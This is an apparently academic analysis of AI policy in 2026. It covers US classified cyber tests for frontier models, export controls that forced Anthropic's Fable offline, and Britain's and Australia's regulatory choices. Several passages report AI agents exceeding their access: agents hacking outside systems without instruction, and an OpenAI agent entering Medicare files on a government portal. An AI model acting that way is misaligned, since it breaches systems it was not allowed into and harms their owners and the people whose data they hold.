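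The classified tests determine which systems count as a "covered frontier model". Keeping the tests secret stops developers from training a model to look harmless on them and attackers from learning which abilities worry the NSA most. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible. The tests measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered.

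A developer that joins the voluntary framework can ask whether its model counts as covered. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and the government helps choose those partners. CISA must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. This requirement partly addresses the complaint that Anthropic's restricted programme for Mythos favoured forty powerful companies over everyone else.

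In section 3(c), Trump barred the use of these provisions to create any mandatory licensing or approval of new models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, a commentary from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, concludes that this clause ruled out Hassett's idea of an FDA for AI. But it also argues that a government test able to detect when a model has become dangerous is the groundwork a mandatory system would need.

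The Commerce Department came out of the drafting with only a consulting role, through the standards agency that houses CAISI. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* that officials then told CAISI to stop its similar testing while they put the order into effect. CAISI had announced its three new agreements only a month earlier. The government had sidelined its most experienced civilian testers in favour of a process with a narrower scope than CAISI's work, which had also covered biological and chemical weapons since 2025.

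On 5 June Trump followed the order with a memorandum for the national security agencies. He told them to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, and to ensure that the systems they adopted were "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This second requirement is the closest the June documents come to addressing loss of control, and it applies only to AI that the government uses.

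### The June controls on Anthropic and OpenAI

Within two weeks of ruling out licensing under the order, the administration used export controls to force two models off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards, to the public on 9 June. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, raised safety concerns with Bessent. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the controls on Fable and the newest Mythos.

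The Brennan Center (2026) called the result a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States. A company with a vast number of users could hardly check everyone's nationality over a weekend. Aldane reported in *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* that Anthropic disabled both models for everybody.

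The controls changed the balance among the departments again. Trump asked Lutnick, whose testers had just lost their role, to take charge. On 15 June Chris Fall, the head of CAISI, met Anthropic with Cairncross and a senior export official. Axios reported that Lutnick had been out of favour for departing from the administration's message in television interviews, but a senior official now said he was "fixing a problem". Lutnick discussed access to advanced models with other governments at the G7 summit in France while his officials held technical meetings in Washington.

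Lutnick and Bessent also had different plans for making money from the companies. Mueller reported that the administration had been considering taking shares in the largest AI developers. Bessent wanted to use the shares to fund "Trump Accounts", a savings scheme for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Neither plan had made much progress by mid-June. Either plan would have given the government a financial interest in models whose release it was also restricting.

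Anthropic and the administration were still negotiating at the end of June, and Mueller reported that the talks might delay work on the executive order. By then the restrictions had spread to OpenAI. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. In July officials were still deciding which companies could use the two developers' newest models.

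The shutdown of Fable was temporary, and by November Anthropic was offering the public a newer version, Fable 5.2. But the episode had shown every developer that the government could take a leading commercial product away from its customers three days after release. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), a newsletter, described the administration's approach in June as a "shadow AI policy", in which officials shaped the industry through individual interventions rather than written rules.

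### The unpublished framework and the argument about licensing

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it did not publish the rules and would not describe them or name the companies that had seen them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the framework with invited companies the next day.

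People briefed at those meetings told Axios that a covered model had to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose risks to national security, but that officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). Open-weight models were exempt, though officials told the companies that the framework might include them later (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026).

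The exemption is hard to defend on security grounds, because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. It is easier to understand as a concession to growth and competition. It also spared officials a practical problem, since Chinese companies make many of the leading open models and would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA.

Several critics argue that the framework amounts to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 showed that the supposedly voluntary programme was a system of compulsory approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation is on the right and the Center is on the left, so the criticism is not simply partisan.

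Their argument depends on what happens to a developer that declines the review. Suppose a company has spent US$2 billion on a new model and plans to release it in September. It doesn't have to give the NSA a month to review the model. But if it declines and officials then become alarmed, Commerce could impose export controls, and the company might lose weeks of sales and its customers' trust. A month's delay is a small loss by comparison, so a sensible company will volunteer.

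The main legal objection, published by Just Security, is that a president cannot create a licensing system by order alone. He needs authority from a statute, and Trump did not invoke one, so courts would quickly stop any attempt to make the review compulsory. This is a good argument about the order but a weaker one about the government's power as a whole, because Congress has given the Commerce Department wide authority to require licences for exports. Lutnick needed nothing more to get Fable withdrawn. A developer might persuade a judge that export law does not reach a chatbot used mainly by Americans, but it would have to keep its model offline, or risk penalties, while it waited for the ruling.

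The critics are therefore mostly right that the arrangement has the effect of licensing, although in some ways it gives companies fewer safeguards. A company that applies for an ordinary licence can read the criteria, expect an answer by a certain date and appeal against a refusal. In Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the result might be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Companies outside the August briefings also worried that they did not know enough about the review to decide whether to join it.

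Supporters of stronger regulation also objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only technology companies have read it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, who argued that the work "belongs in a civilian agency" where people could see and question it, not "buried inside the national security apparatus".

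The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public did not know, including which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The question of sharing mattered greatly to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested American models before their release.

### Bessent between Washington and Beijing

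Bessent was also negotiating with China about AI while he helped write the rules at home. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two delegations discussed a protocol for keeping the most powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent thought China was interested only because the United States was ahead, and that he therefore considered keeping the lead "of utmost importance".

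Bessent gave his clearest ranking of the dangers on 23 June at the Economic Club of New York, where he said the "biggest risk" of AI was that China would overtake the United States. *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article republished by Senator Jim Banks's office, includes the remark, and Asia Business Daily's *US Treasury Chief Predicts Oil Price Drop, Slower Inflation as Hostilities End* reports it in slightly different words. The prepared text of the speech, which the Treasury published as *Remarks from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*, omits the remark and mentions AI only in a list of industries in which America must lead, alongside shipbuilding and pharmaceuticals.

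Bessent evidently made the remark outside his prepared speech, probably while taking questions. It is therefore weak evidence of official Treasury policy, but perhaps better evidence of what he thinks. It also fits what he had been saying since April.

The next morning, Bessent said the lead mattered so much because once a country is in front, its models start to train themselves and "it's very difficult for anyone to catch you", according to the transcript published by CNBC (2026). Researchers who worry about loss of control fear the same process, because people may understand each new model less well if earlier models did most of the work to build it. Bessent mentioned it only as an advantage. He also promised not to let other countries "bog us down with regulations".

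In September the negotiations produced something closer to a safety measure. On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two governments hold regular talks on AI and notify each other of safety problems. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The channel could help if an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese hospitals, because Beijing might otherwise think the attack was deliberate.

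By then Trump had said he wanted a new AI czar, and on 22 September *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported that the White House was considering Bessent. Three days later Trump ruled him out, writing on social media that Bessent did not want the job and was doing too well at the Treasury to move. *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (The Straits Times, 2026) also reported that Trump himself had repeatedly played down the risks of AI and argued that it needed no further regulation.

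On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Bessent and Vice President JD Vance as members too.

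The Force is only weak evidence that the security agencies prevailed. Two of its four leaders come from intelligence and defence, but Clayton spent most of his career in finance and was once the country's chief regulator of stock markets, and Kupor was a partner in a venture capital firm that invests heavily in technology. The Force also has no budget or legal powers. It coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Ferguson was investigating two of the AI companies when Trump appointed him.

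Bessent and the security agencies both kept their influence. Bessent announced the Shenzhen agreement on military AI in November, and AI companies took their discoveries about encryption to the government before telling the public.

### Which concerns won

US policy on AI risks gave the most weight to cyber security in 2026. The Congressional Research Service found nine tasks in the June order, all of which concern defending computer systems, testing hacking ability or prosecuting hackers. The NSA gained the power to decide which models should get special attention. The Treasury secretary worked hardest to get the order, though an intelligence agency might have asked for much the same one.

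The officials who cared most about growth limited what the security agencies could do. The review is voluntary and short, leaves out open-weight models, and gives the government no formal power to block a release. Bessent accepted these limits and defended them in the Senate. The Treasury was also still promoting AI adoption. In May, at the end of its series of meetings on AI in finance, Bessent told the industry that the countries that deployed AI most effectively would "shape the next era of growth", according to a U.S. Treasury statement (2026).

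Every side cited rivalry with China. Trump did so when he cancelled the order in May, and Bessent did so to explain why Washington was in a position to negotiate. Critics also used it to argue against the June controls, with Stratfor warning that limits on American models might hand Chinese developers a victory. But the goal of staying ahead did not settle every dispute, since Lutnick forced the best American models offline in June.

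Concern about losing control of AI had little influence on US policy. The Congressional Research Service described a shift from AI safety, which includes making systems follow human values, to AI security, which means protecting AI systems and the country from attack. The June order mentions AI agents only as tools that a criminal might use. Officials took more interest after OpenAI and others disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems without being instructed to. Their responses included the incident channel with China, the consumer protection investigation, and a one-page accord without penalties that companies signed at the White House in September.

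Jobs and biological weapons received even less attention, since Trump's order mentioned neither. Omitting jobs is defensible, because one order cannot cover everything and other agencies deal with employment. Omitting biological weapons is harder to justify, even though other agencies deal with disease, because the government was designing tests for the most capable models anyway and could have included questions about pathogens with little extra work.

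### Bureaucratic politics and securitisation

Graham Allison argued that officials see the dangers their own departments can act on, and his theory fits others besides Bessent. Lutnick's department controls exports, and he used export controls. The cyber office proposed new cyber tests, and the officials fought over jurisdiction much as the admirals and Air Force leaders in Allison's account had. Campaigning against loss of control over AI would have made Bessent a counterexample to the theory, but he never did so.

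Cairncross and Hassett do not fit the theory well. Cairncross worked only on cyber security, so he would be expected to be the most alarmed official in Washington, but his colleagues accused him of lacking urgency. He may have been just as worried as they were but had fewer staff, or he may have objected to the Treasury taking over his work. Hassett's post gave him strong reason to protect growth, but he proposed the strictest rule.

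The theory also explains timing poorly. The Treasury had the same responsibilities in 2025, when the administration was removing safeguards, as in 2026. By then the technology had changed, and a few people who opposed regulation had left. Two important decisions, to cancel the May signing and to keep Bessent at the Treasury, depended heavily on the President, who has no department of his own to defend.

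Securitisation theory holds that officials can take an issue out of ordinary politics by persuading an audience that it threatens survival. Much of what the theory predicts did happen. The government classified its tests, kept its framework secret and had a popular product shut down without a public hearing. Trahan's complaint that oversight was disappearing into the national security apparatus closely matches the process the theory describes.

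The speeches fit securitisation theory less well. Officials justified these measures by pointing to software flaws, banks and hospitals, and seldom claimed that AI threatened the nation's existence. Bessent did talk about survival when he warned that it would be "game over", but he meant defeat by China and was arguing for building faster. Trump spent most of the year telling people not to worry. The government took exceptional measures anyway, which supports the later scholars who look for securitisation in the routine work of agencies as well as in dramatic public claims.

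Ordinary politics continued alongside the secrecy. Companies lobbied and won concessions, senators questioned Bessent in public, and members of both parties proposed a law to move oversight to civilians. If Congress passes something like the FRONTIER Act, the secret arrangements of 2026 will look like a stopgap. Otherwise, the NSA will keep deciding which models to examine, using tests the public cannot see.

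## Which view prevailed in Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia rely mainly on frontier models that American companies build, so neither government can withdraw one at its source, as Washington did in June 2026. In 2025 both governments put growth first. Britain postponed a promised law on the most powerful models, and Australia dropped a plan for compulsory safeguards. Both became more worried in 2026, after AI agents broke into government systems, but by December Britain had responded mainly with money, plans and diplomacy.

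### Britain's growth plan

Keir Starmer's government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the plan, and the science and technology department was responsible for carrying it out. Starmer agreed to take forward all 50 of Clifford's recommendations. Britain would increase the computing power available to researchers twentyfold by 2030 and create "AI growth zones", where companies could get planning permission and electricity for data centres more quickly. The government cited an estimate that AI could be worth an average of £47 billion a year to the economy over a decade. It set aside £2 billion for the plan in its June 2025 spending review.

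Clifford wanted every regulator to report each year on how it had helped AI to produce innovation and growth. He did not ask them to report the harms they had prevented, so an official who stopped a dangerous product would have had little to report. But he saw no conflict between growth and testing, and he also recommended that ministers keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute, whose forerunner he had helped to set up.

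Starmer was still optimistic in June 2026, when he praised AI's effect on the country while urging technology companies to do more to keep people safe (Moore, 2026, *Keir Starmer says the UK is “on the precipice of something truly extraordinary”*).

### From safety to security

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after giving its forerunner £100 million. In February 2025 Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He announced the change around the time of the Munich Security Conference, days after Britain and the United States refused to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris.

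Kyle said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He kept its research on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and added a team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child abuse images. The institute's scientists also continued to study loss of control, even though the word "security" usually suggests a human enemy. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. Its work on the most extreme risks changed little, but its research into whether models treat some groups unfairly did change.

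The new name may have helped protect the institute. The Trump administration disliked the word "safety" and removed it from the name of the American institute four months later. An institute that tested whether models could help make a nerve agent was probably easier to defend in Washington than one associated with bias. The new name gave the institute no legal power, however, and developers still chose whether to let it test their models.

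### The bill that did not arrive

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November Kyle said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements compulsory and turn the institute into an independent body. Ministers then postponed the bill several times. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. A separate dispute over whether developers could train models on copyrighted work without permission also delayed the bill.

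Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, said in a letter of 23 September 2026 to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, that he was keeping every possible kind of intervention under consideration. But at that autumn's Labour conference he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). He argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass or outmanoeuvre human control. He said the country lacked the electricity and data centres to build it, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model.

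John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quoted, said Narayan overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed work may have to pay the owners damages, but that is different from a ban on training. Narayan's argument also did not address the danger that worried many of his critics, because a model trained in California can attack a British hospital even if no one builds anything in Britain.

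### Washington stops the British tests

The institute's reliance on voluntary access became a problem in September 2026. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model for testing. Two weeks later it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Scott Bessent had accused the head of that office, Sean Cairncross, of moving too slowly on AI.

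A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. This makes some sense because each additional organisation with a powerful hacking model is another place someone could steal it from. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and a second team of testers might find a danger the first missed. The official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic offered the model in question, Mythos 5.1, only to a group of American organisations and said it was working with the government to expand access.

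The White House reversed its position within weeks. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that developers could again give the institute early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributed the reversal to private lobbying by Narayan. The next day Narayan told Parliament that officials had worked with the companies and the US government to keep the institute's access, and that its scientists were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

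Britain got its access back by persuasion but did not gain a legal right to it. The White House could repeat its request when the next model is ready.

### The October 2026 plans

Narayan announced a set of AI security plans on 12 October. By then he was a minister in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, and Burnham had given him a seat at the cabinet table. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes him calling frontier AI "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power". He also warned that a major breach in Britain was "likely, if not inevitable".

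In the speech, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Narayan recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories but had nobody to enforce them until 1833, when it appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. The AI Security Institute had experts but, unlike the factory inspectors, it had no statute to enforce and no right to enter a business without the owner's consent.

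His most developed plan was to use frontier AI to find flaws in the government's own software. Two pilot programmes had already found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across 18 departments. A central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026).

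Narayan also wanted a plan for emergencies in which AI agents cause serious harm. The institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture and digital department would work out how the government should identify what had gone wrong, contain the incident and help the people affected. It might spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. He promised to explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders check what developers say about their systems.

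Only one plan involved legislation. Ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already in the House of Lords, to require reports of serious AI incidents and near misses, such as an AI agent trying and failing to enter a water company's network. The Cabinet Office said ministers were also looking at how the bill could protect hospitals and utilities from loss of control over AI, a danger the head of MI5 had raised briefly in a speech a year earlier.

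*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported in late October that the government had tabled a new clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This would go much further than anything Narayan had announced. But when the Prime Minister's Office summarised the bill a month later in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), it mentioned only tougher rules for essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers, including a requirement to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

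| British policy | Who led | Public money | Legal power over AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Opportunities Action Plan | Science and technology department | £2 billion in the 2025 spending review | None |
| AI Security Institute | Science and technology department at first | £100 million for its forerunner, then a share of the two sums below | None; companies take part voluntarily |
| Promised AI bill | Science and technology department at first | None | None; ministers never introduced it |
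| October 2026 security plans | Cabinet Office | £500 million in the Budget and £200 million earlier, for testing and cyber defence together | Under discussion in the cyber bill |

The £500 million also has to help protect schools, hospitals and councils. The growth plan received far more money in 2025 than testing and cyber defence did.

### The Prime Minister's warning and the Business Secretary's refusal

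In late November attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits. Burnham told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He added that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Victims looking harder for signs of AI could explain some of that rise, but probably not most of it.

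Burnham was at least as concerned about AI that helps to build better AI. He read to the committee from a letter by the AI Security Institute, which believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

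Burnham proposed four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check their work, and the technology should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He wanted the G20 countries to agree to these in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency. At home he set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to pass the cyber bill. The government would add only a commitment to review whether the bill should cover government services, so the bill's new duties might not apply to a department like the one that had just been attacked.

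The argument over legislation then divided the government roughly as Graham Allison would have expected. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, said in a speech that testing AI before release should become the norm. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, told the BBC that such testing should not become a legal duty. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that his main fear was that developers would keep their best models out of Britain. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reported that he thought domestic legislation could not slow the most advanced AI.

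Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Suppose a developer earns 4% of its revenue there, and compulsory testing delays each release by a month. Losing all its British sales for one month in the year would cost it about a third of 1% of its revenue, whereas leaving the country would cost it the whole 4%. A developer that cared only about money would accept the tests. Reynolds's fear is more realistic if the American government makes the decision, because it would not be weighing a company's British sales. Officials told the *Guardian* that the institute could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator, and the events of September gave them good reason to worry.

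Reynolds was defending the government's existing position. By 2 December ministers planned to seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argued that Britain could lead on preventing loss of control through the G20 but needed the support of both the United States and China. If either refuses, waiting for an agreement would leave British law unchanged.

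### Australia drops its guardrails

Australia came closer than Britain to writing detailed rules. In September 2024 Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. An employer that used AI to choose between job applicants, for example, might have had to test the system, keep records, tell applicants about it and let them challenge the result. Husic's department asked the public whether to put the guardrails into existing laws, a new framework law or a single AI Act covering the whole economy.

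After Labor won the May 2025 election, Husic lost his place in the ministry and Tim Ayres took over the portfolio. That August the Productivity Commission called for a pause on the guardrails until agencies had checked existing law for gaps. ACS, a professional body for technology workers, said the government was still preparing to regulate at the time, possibly through an AI Act. The Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, welcomed the Commission's report and said the government could "chart a middle course". Trade unions wanted an AI Act and protection against job losses.

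Alex Antic, an AI specialist at the University of New South Wales, thought the pause was a mistake. In The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* (2025), he argued that the checks should improve the guardrails instead of postponing them. He doubted that small amendments could deal with models that deceive people, use other software and make their own plans, because consumer law and medical device rules were not designed for such behaviour. He also warned that Australia might regulate AI only after the harm was plain, as it had with social media.

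On 2 December 2025 Ayres published the National AI Plan, which said the government would rely on existing laws and regulators and would not make the ten guardrails compulsory. A week earlier he had announced the AI Safety Institute, which would advise those regulators. The institute received A$29.9 million but had no power to make developers hand over their models.

### Did the Productivity Commission cause the change?

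The timing suggests that the Commission's view prevailed. Less than four months after it recommended a pause, the government dropped the guardrails and adopted the Commission's approach of starting with existing law. The Commission had also given ministers a figure of A$116 billion to weigh against the demands for regulation, while supporters of the guardrails had no comparable estimate of the harm they would prevent.

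But the guardrails were only a proposal for consultation, and the government had never promised to enact them. Husic, the minister who believed in them, had left the ministry three months before the Commission reported, and in August 2025 he was still arguing for an AI Act as a backbencher. Chalmers, the Treasurer, had also ordered the inquiry himself, and because he had asked for ways to raise productivity, he would have had some idea of what it would recommend.

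The dispute over copyright is a rough test of the Commission's influence. In the same interim report, the Commission asked for views on letting developers train AI on copyrighted material without permission. Musicians' organisations objected, and Ayres said the next day that the government had no plans to change the law. In October the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out the exception. Ministers were therefore willing to ignore the Commission on AI when they disagreed with it. The Commission did not force the decision to drop the guardrails, but it probably made that decision easier and quicker by giving ministers an independent body's reasons for something they were already inclined to do.

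### The Medicare breach

Six months after the National AI Plan appeared, an OpenAI agent researching health statistics accessed files on a government portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Carrillo (2026), in *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*, dates the access to June 2026. The government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age magazine, November 2026).

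The three-month silence is a good test of the decision to rely on existing law. Australia's privacy law already requires many organisations to report serious breaches of personal information, but the duty falls on whoever holds the information, not whoever broke in, and an agency cannot report a breach it hasn't noticed. If OpenAI had no clear duty to tell the government, officials had not closed in time the kind of gap that the Productivity Commission wanted them to look for.

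Defenders of the Commission could reply that a technology-neutral law would fix the problem. Parliament could require any company to report promptly when it learns that its software, whether or not it uses AI, has entered someone else's computer without permission. The guardrails would have required tests and records, but it is far from certain that they would have prevented the breach, because a model can pass many tests and still misbehave on a task that nobody tried. A reporting duty would have done nothing until OpenAI knew what its agent had done. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that compulsory reporting would have little effect unless companies also monitored their agents as they worked.

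By November the Australian government was planning tougher regulation, which Information Age called a crackdown. The breach had also changed the argument in Britain. Narayan used it as his example of what was likely to happen there.

### Economic defaults and security responses

Australia fits a pattern in which economic agencies set policy in normal times and security concerns prevail after an incident. The government relied on existing law while the dangers were mostly forecasts, then planned new rules after an AI agent entered one of its systems. The direct effects were minor, so the vividness of the incident seems to have mattered more than the scale of the harm.

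Britain fits the pattern less well. Sunak set up the institute before any serious incident, while promising not to rush into regulation. In July 2026 the Foreign Secretary, Yvette Cooper, called AI the greatest security challenge of the next decade, according to The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026). That was two months before the Medicare breach came to light but after Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model. In Britain, as in Washington, a demonstration of what a model could do may have been as persuasive as actual damage.

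British ministers also responded to the incidents without accepting everything that security officials wanted. Security concerns led them to agree to the October plans, the £500 million and a cabinet committee, but not to a legal duty to test models before release, which the Business Secretary opposed. An economic ministry has little reason to resist funding and committees because they place little burden on AI companies, whereas a legal duty to test would place more.

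The European Union, by contrast, set compulsory rules before any major incident, in its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. In November 2025, after delays in writing technical standards and complaints about Europe's competitiveness, the European Commission proposed simplifying the law and postponing its main rules on high-risk AI from August 2026 until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. It left in place the duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Economic arguments can therefore weaken an existing law as well as prevent a new one. American developers have kept selling most of their models in Europe, which counts against Reynolds's fear, though the EU's market of 450 million people gives it much more bargaining power than Britain has with 70 million.

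### Other explanations

Public opinion does not explain the earlier decisions well. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, only 30% of Australians thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed, and 77% thought regulation was necessary. The Australian government dropped the guardrails that year. In Britain, 72% of people surveyed by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in 2025 said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, while ministers were postponing the bill. Voters may want regulation without caring enough about it to change their vote. Break-ins at a health insurer and a benefits department may have made them care more.

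Elections and changes of leader had some effect. Husic might have gone on fighting for the guardrails inside the government if he had kept his post in the reshuffle. Burnham, who replaced Starmer in 2026 without a general election, made AI safety a personal cause and brought it more attention. But he led the same party, which had been elected on a promise of binding rules, and his Business Secretary still refused to legislate.

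Industry lobbying pushed in different directions. Technology companies got what many of them wanted on the Australian guardrails but lost to musicians and writers on copyright. In Britain, Burnham said some people inside the AI laboratories had told him governments needed to intervene because even they were worried about the pace of progress. Other companies, including Palo Alto Networks, supported the government's attention to incidents but warned that heavy regulation would make Britain less competitive.

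American pressure is the most convincing of these explanations for Britain. Ministers delayed the bill in 2025 partly to stay close to Washington, lost access to American models for several weeks in 2026, and then said they weren't making tests compulsory because they feared losing access. The evidence is weaker for Australia. President Trump threatened tariffs in August 2025 against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, but Australian ministers gave domestic reasons for dropping the guardrails, most of which the Productivity Commission had already supplied. American pressure also cannot explain why Burnham became so worried about losing control of AI, because Trump spent most of the year telling people they had little to fear.
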